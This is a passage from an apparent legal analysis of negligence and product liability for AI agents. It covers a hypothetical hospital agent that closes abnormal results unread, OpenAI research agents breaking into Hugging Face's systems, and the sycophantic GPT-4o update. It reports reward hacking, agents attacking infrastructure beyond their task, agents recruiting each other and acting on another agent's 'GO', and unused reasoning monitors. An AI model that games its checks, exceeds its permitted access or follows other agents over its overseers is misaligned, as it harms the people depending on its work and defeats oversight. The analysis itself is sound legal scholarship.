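Suppose the released agent leaves 40 of 1,000 abnormal results unread and the corrected one leaves 10. Then r₁ is 4%, r₀ is 1% and the share is 75%. The share is above half only when r₁ is more than twice r₀. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, used that threshold in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995). It required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to offer statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk.

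The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that the corrected agent's 10 failures are all among the original 40. If some occur in other files, the correction would have prevented more than 30 of the original 40 failures. The expert can get closer to the patient's own case by running the patient's results through both versions a few hundred times. No drug trial can repeat one patient's treatment in this way. Sample size still matters. A comparison of 4 failures in 100 runs with 1 in 100 also gives a share of 75%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

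The measured rates also help with detection. If the agent ignores 4% of abnormal results, a test with 100 independent results would catch it about 98% of the time. Keeping the earlier estimates for recognition and response, and using the 75% share for avoidance, the patient's case comes to

0.98 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53

before any dispute about the cancer itself. The rerun has turned two of the four guesses into measurements. It cannot show whether anyone at the company would have read the test results or acted on them, so the patient also needs emails, release procedures and testimony about how the developer handled similar problems.

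The developer will argue that the expert assumed a better correction than a careful company would have made. If such a company would only have added a line to the instructions, the expert should measure the effect of that change, not of a complete retraining. The choice of correction also depends on why the agent misbehaved. Aditya and Gerson stress in *Why did my model do that?* that a confused model and a scheming one need different fixes, even when their behavior looks the same.

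Sometimes the original model is unavailable. OpenAI has restricted access to the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, so an expert without a court order would have to use a related one. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* warns against extrapolating from one model to another and recommends experiments that remove or change one factor. Small differences in training can change how a model cheats, so a court should give results from a substitute much less weight unless the expert shows that the two models behave alike on other tasks.

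### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind. After the intrusion, it built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the software and standing instructions OpenAI uses in its products. If r₀ is one hundredth of r₁, the attributable share is 99%.

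That figure comes from preliminary experiments, and "can" suggests that it did not hold in every setting. It also measures a tendency of individual agents, whereas Hugging Face suffered one combined attack. The difference is large when many agents are running, and METR wrote that OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands. If 20,000 independent agents each had a 1-in-100 chance of starting a break-in, at least one would almost certainly do so. If each agent's chance were a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one break-in would still be 86%. The attributable share for the break-in would then be only about 14%.

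If each agent's original chance were 1 in 1,000, the same hundredfold cut would reduce the chance of a break-in to 18%, for a share of 82%. The real agents were not independent, because they recruited one another through the message board. Fewer willing agents might therefore have meant a weaker group, so an expert for Hugging Face would need to rerun groups of agents as well as single ones.

Another limit of the comparison is that OpenAI changed the agents' working conditions, not whether anyone had tested them beforehand. It therefore supports a claim that OpenAI was careless to run the agents without safeguards it already had. To connect the figure to a missing test, Hugging Face would have to show that the test would have led OpenAI to switch those safeguards on. OpenAI would reply that it left them off deliberately, to measure the models' full ability. That explains the missing filters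 against hacking better than the missing instructions to stay within bounds, because such instructions need not make a model any worse at hacking its assigned target.

OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the August version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence on detection, but the July version might have done worse, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

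### Later fixes and later analyses

In federal court, Rule 407 would keep some of this material from the jury, because it bars using precautions taken after a harm to prove negligence. These precautions include OpenAI's stricter isolation of its research systems, its wider monitoring and its new rules for pausing experiments. The rule does not bar using them to prove causation, but a judge may still exclude the evidence if jurors are likely to treat it as an admission of fault.

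Rule 407 applies only to measures taken after the harm in question. Hugging Face's servers came under attack on 11 July, so the rule does not exclude evidence of the repairs that OpenAI made on 5 and 6 July. Hugging Face could use those repairs to show what OpenAI knew and how narrowly it responded.

Courts generally distinguish a later analysis from a later fix. In *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics* (2006), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Rule 407 does not exclude an investigation after an accident, because an investigation by itself would not have made the accident less likely. By that reasoning, a jury could hear about the hundredfold reduction and the retrospective test of the monitor, but not necessarily about OpenAI's decision to use the monitor more widely. OpenAI could object that its new evaluation is a safety measure. A judge could respond by admitting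 the measurements but excluding the fact that OpenAI made the evaluation routine.

The company's comments on its own conduct are also analysis. OpenAI's technical report says only that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but its blog post of the same day says "should have". Hugging Face's lawyers would quote the blog post. Admitting such findings gives companies another reason to investigate less, or to protect the work with legal privilege. But if courts excluded them, the people who need the best evidence of what a test would have changed would often be unable to use it.

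### Other people's flaws, passwords and instructions

Other people usually contribute to the harm, so a defendant may dispute liability even after proof that a test would have prevented it. The defendant may argue that someone else's later act was an intervening cause, meaning one that breaks the legal connection between its carelessness and the injury. American courts generally reject that argument when the risk of such an act was part of what made the defendant careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site, injuring a worker. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because a proper barrier was meant to keep cars out, whatever the reason they left the road.

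The software flaws in the Hugging Face attack are a weak excuse for OpenAI. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, made by the company JFrog, and in Hugging Face's own systems. These flaws existed before the agents found them, so they were conditions of the attack rather than later acts by anyone. OpenAI was also testing how well its models exploit software flaws, and it isolated the models because they might find one that nobody knew about.

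OpenAI has a somewhat better argument about the exposed passwords. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, and the agents used such credentials to get further into the system. Whoever published them may have been careless, and a jury could assign that person part of the fault. But that should not excuse OpenAI entirely, because people often leave passwords in public places and hackers routinely look for them. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in two incidents in May. If staff knew of those incidents by early July, the company could hardly call the later use of credentials extraordinary.

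In the hospital case, the developer will probably blame an instruction. A nurse telling the agent to clear the queue by six o'clock is ordinary use, which the developer should have expected from busy staff. If the hospital switches off some alerts because there are too many, the developer can ask the jury to reduce its share of the fault, but hospitals do this often enough that the developer is unlikely to escape liability altogether. A manager's order to hide abnormal results is much more likely to break the causal connection between the missing test and the harm, because it is deliberate human wrongdoing. The developer would then have to show that the agent closed the patient's file because of the order. Rerunning the agent without the order could test this.

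Instructions from other agents should not count as intervening causes. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A human accomplice who gave that order might share the liability. But this order came from an agent in OpenAI's own experiment, so it is further evidence of what OpenAI had failed to control.

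## Product defect claims in the United States

If the patient cannot prove that the missing test would have prevented the harm, they can instead claim that the agent was defective. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes. The jury examines the agent as released, usually by comparing it with a safer version, and gives much less weight to the developer's conduct.

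A design claim removes several steps from the proof of causation. The patient has to show only that a safer agent would probably have avoided the injury. In the rerun example, the probability of that was 75%, before any dispute about the cancer itself. The probability for the claim about the missing test was about 53%, because the test had to expose the behaviour and the developer had to understand it and act.

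The failure to test can still affect damages. Courts have awarded punitive damages against manufacturers that knew of an increased risk and failed to study it adequately, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026).

Product liability law does not cover every victim. It applies to companies that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI never sold the internal research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. It generally excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer deceived by an AI sales agent. Courts also tend to treat hospitals as service providers, so the patient would bring the product claim against the developer and sue the hospital for negligence.

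### Whether an AI system is a product

Courts developed product liability for physical goods and have often treated software as a service. The most important AI decision so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida suit over a teenager's suicide. The company argued that its app was a service and that product law does not cover ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app" (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026).

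Rinkerman describes two cases that Conway used to draw this line. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game *Mortal Kombat* had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for that purpose, because the alleged harm came from its expressive content. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida court treated Lyft's app as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed a defect in the app. The hospital agent is much more like the Lyft app, because the patient's complaint is about what the agent did to a file.

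Conway also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker. The plaintiff alleged that Google's technology went into the app and that Google played a substantial part in integrating it. A company that trains a general model and helps a customer turn it into a medical agent could face a similar claim.

*Garcia* is weak authority, however. Conway was deciding whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and in July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal at that stage. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision.

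California's trial courts have been less receptive. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims against social media companies but allowed negligence claims to continue. A federal judge in Oakland, hearing similar suits a month later, considered each feature separately and let some of the product claims proceed. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), *Garcia* reflects the same approach, in which judges ask whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a safety mechanism. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is still unclear whether courts will extend strict product liability to language models. The patient should therefore plead negligence as well.

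### Showing that a safer design was available

American law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful it was. Most courts would probably treat specification gaming as a design defect, even though the agent does something its makers did not intend. The developer's own reward produced the tendency, and every copy of the agent shares it because every copy has the same weights.

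Many states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), under which a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that the jury weighs an alternative design instead of a precaution the developer could have taken. The risk must still be foreseeable, so a developer that released its agent in 2019 would have much the same defence as in negligence.

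The patient has to name an alternative design and show that it would have worked. The cheapest alternative might be a rule in the records software that refuses to close a file the agent has not opened. But an agent trained to close files might then open each one for a moment and close it anyway. In the rerun example, correcting the reward cut the failures from 40 in 1,000 to 10, so the attributable share was at least 75%. If the rule cut them only to 25, the share would be at least 37.5%, which is too low to show causation on those figures alone. Because a fix aimed at one trick may only lead the agent to another, an expert has to rerun the agent with the proposed change.

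The developer can object that the alternative design proposed by the patient's expert would create a different problem. An agent rewarded for sending alerts may send far too many, and doctors who receive hundreds of false alarms start to ignore them. The alternative has to be reasonable as a whole, so the expert should count its false alarms as well as the results it misses.

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) objects more generally that the search for an alternative design is poorly suited to AI because no specific piece of programming produces a given output. This is true of the weights but less true of the reward, the instructions and the agent's permissions, which engineers chose and can change one at a time.

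The patient does not have to prove that the developer should have run a test, but in California the lack of one can badly weaken the defence. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that never measured how often its agent closed files unread would have little evidence about the risks to show the jury. Most other states leave the burden of proof with the claimant.

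### What an ordinary user would expect

Under *Barker*, a claimant in California can also prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Florida relies mainly on this test and does not require an alternative design. The patient would argue that nobody who buys software to review blood tests expects it to mark them as reviewed without opening them. The developer's testing and good faith are irrelevant under this test.

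In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined this test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The claimant's ankles broke when a crash forced a wheel into the floor of her car, and the court thought ordinary drivers had no settled expectation about how a car should behave in that collision. A developer would argue that AI agents are at least as technical. This argument is strong if the agent misread a borderline result, since few people know what error rate to expect, but weak if the log shows that the agent never opened the file.

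Publicity about reward hacking makes it easier to prove that the developer should have foreseen it, but harder to argue that users expected the agent to do the work properly. For now, most patients and nurses have probably never heard of reward hacking, and knowing that AI makes mistakes is different from expecting it to skip the work.

### Warnings

A product can also be defective because its seller failed to warn of a danger. The patient would argue that the developer should have told the hospital that the agent might close results unread, and that staff needed to check a sample of closed files. A hospital cannot learn what to look for from a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

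California's version of the rule covers risks that were known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the company distributed the product. By late 2025, published research on reward hacking supported a warning about unread files but not an estimate of how often they would occur in a hospital. *Valentine v. Baxter* would make it hard for the patient to argue that a test would have produced that estimate.

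The patient also has to prove that a warning would have changed the outcome. In *Garcia*, the boy's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers, which was enough at that stage. The hospital's managers would have to testify that, if warned, they would have checked closed files or refused to buy the agent. They have an incentive to say so because it shifts blame to the developer. The developer's lawyers will ask what the hospital did about earlier warnings on other software.

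A warning does not excuse a bad design if the developer could reasonably have made the agent safer. A hospital that buys an agent to save staff time gains little if staff have to reopen every file.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Under the malfunction doctrine, stated in Section 3 of the product liability *Restatement*, a claimant does not have to identify the defect in a product. A jury may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and was not solely the result of other causes. This helps claimants when nobody can say exactly what was wrong with the product, perhaps because the accident destroyed it.

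A federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to software in 2013, letting a claim against Toyota go to trial. The claim alleged that an elderly woman's Camry had accelerated by itself. Her experts had found flaws in the throttle software but could not reproduce the crash or say which flaw had caused it. The judge held that a jury could still infer a defect from the evidence under Georgia law.

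This inference could help a patient who cannot afford reruns, or who cannot get them because the developer has retired the model. The patient would have to prove only that the agent closed an abnormal result without opening it and that nobody had told it to, not that specification gaming was the reason. That would still require the hospital's log and evidence that rules out a manager's order or a failure in the hospital's own system. Whether the developer tested for the behaviour is irrelevant to the inference, although good test results could help the developer argue that something else was to blame.

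The inference of a defect is much weaker for ordinary errors. Even a sound diagnostic tool misses some cancers, so one missed cancer does not suggest a defect. If the agent opened the file, read the value and judged it normal, the patient will probably need an expert to show a defect.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is the clearest public example of a commercial release that raises these questions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI reported on 2 May that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

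OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It also found that the model's memory of past conversations could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called that the wrong decision. Users' approval was poor evidence of safety because the training had rewarded the model for winning it. A trial that measures the same proxy that training rewarded cannot show where that proxy differs from what the developer wanted.

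The alternative design is unusually easy to identify because the previous version of GPT-4o was already in use, and OpenAI went back to it within days. OpenAI could also have left out the ratings or given them less weight. The company could reply that ratings teach a model useful things, such as which answers are wrong, but it would have to explain why that benefit required a version it soon withdrew. In federal court, Rule 407 would restrict evidence of the withdrawal in claims over earlier injuries. California state courts allow such evidence in strict product liability claims under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

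Proving that the older version would have prevented a particular injury is harder. An expert can give the hospital agent the same queue twice, but a user who receives a more sceptical reply will write something different next. A rerun can therefore test single replies but cannot recreate weeks of conversation. The older version also flattered people at times, so the relevant measure is the difference between the two versions.

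This was specification gaming if OpenAI wanted honest, useful answers and the model earned approval by flattering people. OpenAI's account supports that reading, though the ratings were one cause among several. It was not specification gaming if OpenAI wanted people to keep talking and accepted flattery as the means.

A design claim can succeed whether or not the behavior was intended, because the jury compares the product with a safer one. Intention matters more to punitive damages, which generally require deliberate or consciously reckless conduct. OpenAI has little room to argue that sycophancy was unforeseeable. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2023, found that human raters sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one.

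### The ChatGPT injury suits

The suits that will test these theories concern suicides, delusions and violence after conversations with ChatGPT. The best known began in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. Their amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict product liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims remain.

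The Raines allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o in May 2024, ahead of a Google event. They also allege that OpenAI changed the model's written instructions so that it would stay in conversations about self-harm instead of refusing them, as earlier instructions had required. If so, the harm came at least partly from the model following its specification rather than gaming it, though a jury could still find the design defective.

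Other complaints allege that the design fault was building the product to increase engagement. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed for a man with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep users talking. It repeats the allegation that testing lasted a single week and quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports similar allegations that OpenAI did not adequately test a "sycophantic design".

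Some claimants' injuries predate the GPT-4o update whose faults OpenAI has admitted. Lines's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April 2025. Lines attempted suicide on 28 March and Adam Raine died on 11 April, so neither could have been harmed by the reward added in that update. Their lawyers can use the admission to show that GPT-4o could become sycophantic and that a less sycophantic design was possible, but they need other evidence about the versions their clients used.

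The shortened testing, if the claimants prove it, matters mainly for negligence and punitive damages. Because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times between its launch and the spring of 2025, a claimant would also have to connect the tests skipped in May 2024 with behaviour still present about ten months later. The strict liability claims avoid that difficulty because they concern the version in use when the harm happened.

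OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025, it responded to the Raines' suit by arguing that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It said that its terms forbade such use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In the suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

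Misuse is a weak defence to a product claim if the seller should have expected it. Distressed people predictably confide in a chatbot that answers at any hour. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million of about 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The repeated referrals to help are better evidence for OpenAI because they bear on whether a safer design would have changed what happened, though their weight depends on what the model wrote between them.

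On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco County Superior Court coordinated twelve suits, including the Raines', as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The court paused the cases until a coordinating judge was appointed. According to the petition for coordination, there is a "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot injuries, so the judge will have few precedents to follow on whether ChatGPT is a product.

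The proceeding has grown quickly. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits and that claimants' lawyers expected at least 50. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same week. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, those suits accuse OpenAI of insufficient safety testing and of using sycophancy to build dependency.

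A federal judge declined in April to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The ruling concerned overlap with the state cases, not the merits (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). By early December 2026, no judge in the coordinated proceeding appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its design was defective.

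### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. On 29 September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. According to the sponsors' summary, the Act prescribes no particular development steps, so it would create no separate duty to test.

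For a design claim, the bill text reproduced by congress.wiki requires the claimant to prove that, when the developer distributed the system, a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. The claimant need not prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define that phrase. The hospital patient could argue that it was manifestly unreasonable to reward the agent for closing medical files whether or not it had read them.

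The bill would also permit, but not require, an inference that a design defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect. The conditions for this inference are nearly the same as those of the malfunction doctrine, so the provision would change little in states that already apply the doctrine to software. Its main effect would be to stop developers from arguing that the doctrine covers only physical goods.

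Another provision would make developers liable for an unreasonably dangerous or defective system even if they had exercised "all possible care". Bexis objects that this puts every type of defect into one category without defining a software defect. The objection is fair for specification gaming, since almost every trained model will exploit some flaw in its score if people look hard enough. A court would need another way to decide which flaws make a model defective, and would probably return to tests based on alternative designs or consumer expectations.

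Bexis also criticises how the bill treats safety rules. Under the bill, a system that broke an applicable safety statute would count as defective with respect to the risks that statute addresses, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. This would matter more if legislatures required tests for specification gaming, because skipping one might then be enough to establish a defect.

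The bill would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability by contract, which would help the hospital recover what it had paid the patient. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) warns that the bill may be unfair to defendants because it would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. A developer could then be sued under the new rules over an agent it had designed and sold before they took effect.

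The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists it as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee, which received it the day it was introduced. Leake Andersson considers it unclear whether the Trump administration would support it, because a December 2025 executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

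## The European Union's product liability rules

The European Union has already enacted much of what the AI LEAD Act proposes. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including AI systems, whether or not they took care. It applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

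A directive takes effect through national law, and the 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. The product liability lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. At least four countries are therefore ready, and several will almost certainly be late.

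In a country that misses the deadline, a consumer generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The consumer may have a claim against the state for failing to legislate, under the EU Court of Justice's decision in *Francovich* (1991).

### Software as a product

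The directive defines "product" to include software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so it treats AI systems as products. American courts still disagree about whether they are. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the latter rule to businesses selling AI agents. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

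Information is not a product, however. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), decided under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could cite that case if its chatbot gave bad advice, though a chatbot's answer is software output, not printed text. The case would help a developer little if its agent closed a medical file or deleted a photograph.

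The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. A volunteer who publishes a model for anyone to use and modify would usually not be liable under the directive, but a company that turned the model into a medical agent could be.

### How a court judges defectiveness

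Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public is entitled to expect, which can differ from what a particular patient or nurse expected. The claimant does not have to propose a safer design or show that the developer should have run a test. If the hospital patient lived in Europe, the main issue would be whether the public is entitled to expect software to open abnormal blood tests before marking them as reviewed.

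The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court also considers its failure to do so. The patient could argue that software meant to alert doctors to abnormal results is such a product. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, but the court may take a recall into account.

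Article 7 also mentions a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Claimants will quote this passage often, but it fits specification gaming imperfectly, because an agent usually learns to game its score in training, before its release. The passage fits an agent that adapts to each customer's feedback better. The preamble also isn't binding by itself, though it helps judges interpret the articles.

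### Court-ordered disclosure

Article 9 gives European claimants a limited version of American discovery. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. A defendant can obtain evidence from the claimant in a similar way.

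This is a considerable change for some countries. Lanphear and colleagues report that Belgium's government acknowledges that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents. A court can also order a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form, and the preamble extends disclosure to documents the company must create by compiling or classifying what it already has. The hospital patient might therefore obtain a table of every session in which the agent closed a file without opening it.

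Disclosure is limited to evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never tested for the behaviour has no results to disclose. An order to compile existing evidence probably can't require a new experiment, and the patient would have to rely on national procedure to get one. German and French judges can appoint an independent expert, who might rerun the agent if the developer cooperates.

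### What the court presumes

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier with five presumptions, each of which the defendant can rebut.

| Trigger | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
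| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The safety-rule presumption covers a product that legally must record its own operation but cannot. Whether the presumption helps the hospital patient depends on which rules apply to the agent, including the logging duties in the EU's AI Act.

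The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that closes a blood test result without reading it has malfunctioned nearly as obviously. As with the American malfunction doctrine, an ordinary misreading of the result would probably not count as an obvious malfunction.

The last presumption was written with cases like AI in mind. The preamble lists machine learning among the things that can make proof too difficult, along with any causal link that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants must argue that proof is too difficult but need not prove that it is. They must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. This presumption helps claimants most in countries with a demanding standard of proof, such as Germany, where judges normally need a degree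 of certainty that silences reasonable doubt. The same rule would help an American claimant much less, because claimants there already have to show only that something is more likely than not.

Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their drafts, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this, because it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. Until a court decides, a claimant who can choose between countries has a reason to prefer those two.

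Under American negligence law, the patient has to prove what a missing test would have shown. Under the EU rules, the lack of test results helps the patient argue that proving the defect is excessively difficult. If the court accepts this, the patient needs only some evidence that a defect is likely, such as the hospital's logs or published research on similar agents.

### How a defendant rebuts them

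A developer can dispute either the conditions that trigger a presumption or the presumed fact itself. It could show that the hospital told the agent to close the files, so there was no malfunction, or that the patient's cancer was already untreatable when the results arrived. It can also deny that proof is excessively difficult, most convincingly by offering the patient's expert a controlled rerun, but the rerun might prove the defect. A developer that tested its agent thoroughly can show how rarely it misbehaves, while one that did no testing can do little more than criticize the claimant's evidence.

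Some defences familiar from American law are unavailable. Under Article 13, a developer is fully liable to the patient even if a third party, such as the hospital, contributed to the damage, though it can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. Only the patient's own fault can reduce the award. The developer also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient.

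A manufacturer of ordinary goods can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. A software developer cannot use this defence for software that remains within its control, which includes software it can update. If an update causes an agent to game its score, the developer is liable just as if it had released the agent that way.

### When nobody could have discovered the defect

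Article 11 contains a defence that seems to suit novel AI behaviour. Under this "development risk defence", a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge.

The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), on the similar defence in the previous directive. Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered" the defect. The European Commission argued that this wording let companies rely on what was normal in their industry, which would turn strict liability back into negligence. The Court of Justice ruled for Britain because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute in that way. But it interpreted the defence strictly. The test is the most advanced knowledge available,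 which the producer is presumed to have, regardless of industry practice or what the producer actually knew.

The court added that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could not be expected to read. Most research on reward hacking is in English and free online, so a developer could hardly call it inaccessible. Other developers cannot read a company's unpublished records about its own models, so they could call those records inaccessible.

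A developer that never tested its agent can still raise the defence, since its own knowledge is irrelevant. But it has to prove that the best available methods would not have found the defect, and it has no test results to support that. Article 11 also makes no allowance for the cost of testing, whereas in an American negligence case the developer might have avoided liability because of that cost.

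Liability is harder to determine when specification gaming is well documented but the agent used a trick that nobody had seen before. The developer will say the defect was the trick, while the claimant will say it was the agent's tendency to pass checks by destructive means. Courts have reached different conclusions in similar disputes over infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew of the risk but had no test for finding infected donations. The English High Court rejected the development risks defence, reasoning that a producer that knows of a risk and supplies the product anyway should bear the loss. In *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999), an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV, because no test could have detected such a recent infection.

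The English reasoning seems closer to the 1997 judgment, and it would defeat the defence in most gaming cases. It also suits AI agents better than it suited blood, because a test can detect gaming without predicting how the agent will do it. A developer can score the agent with a second, hidden grader, or count the files it destroys, and discover a tendency that the developer could not have described in advance. The defence remains arguable if the behaviour is so rare that no feasible number of trials would have revealed it, or if the agent behaved well in every kind of test then available.

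The parties may also dispute the date at which the court measures knowledge. Article 11 mentions both the time of release and the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, but it joins them with "or", so a developer could argue that the release date is enough. The preamble does not settle the point, because one paragraph mentions only the period of control and another mentions both. The period of control may last for years if the developer can still update the agent. If that period counts, a developer that released its agent in January 2027 would have to keep up with research published in 2028.

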